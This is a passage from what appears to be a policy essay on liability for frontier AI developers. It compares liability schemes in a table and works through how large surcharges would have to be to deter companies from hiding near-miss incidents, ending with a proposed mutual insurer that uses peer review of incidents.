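| Near-miss damages | The harm, its cause, and the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen | Yes, if near misses are frequent enough | Strong, since one near miss could cost hundreds of millions of dollars |
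| ARCH Act | That the developer's models caused 100 deaths or another listed harm | Not for the largest disasters | Strong when the total is close to the threshold |
| Capability-based insurance | The model's abilities before release, and liability afterwards | Up to its own assets plus the policy limit | Moderate, since incidents raise premiums but concealment can void the cover |
| Severity-graded sums | The cause and grade of each injury | Not for the largest disasters | Weak for trivial harm, strong for grave harm |
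| Duties triggered by reach | The number of users and the broken duty | Yes, because fines can be moderate | Weak, if silence costs more than reporting |

Lawmakers could discourage developers from hiding near misses by charging more for the hidden ones. If outsiders discover one hidden near miss in three, a developer facing the $300 million surcharge can cut its expected payment to $100 million by saying nothing. To remove that advantage, the surcharge for a hidden near miss would have to be above $900 million, which a company worth $5 billion could pay. But if outsiders discovered only one in 20, the surcharge would have to exceed $6 billion, more than the company is worth.

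At that point a larger penalty no longer helps, and someone has to find more of the incidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce standards and have peers review incidents. Those peers would be rival developers, who would share the cost of the next failure and be better placed than most regulators to understand what went wrong.
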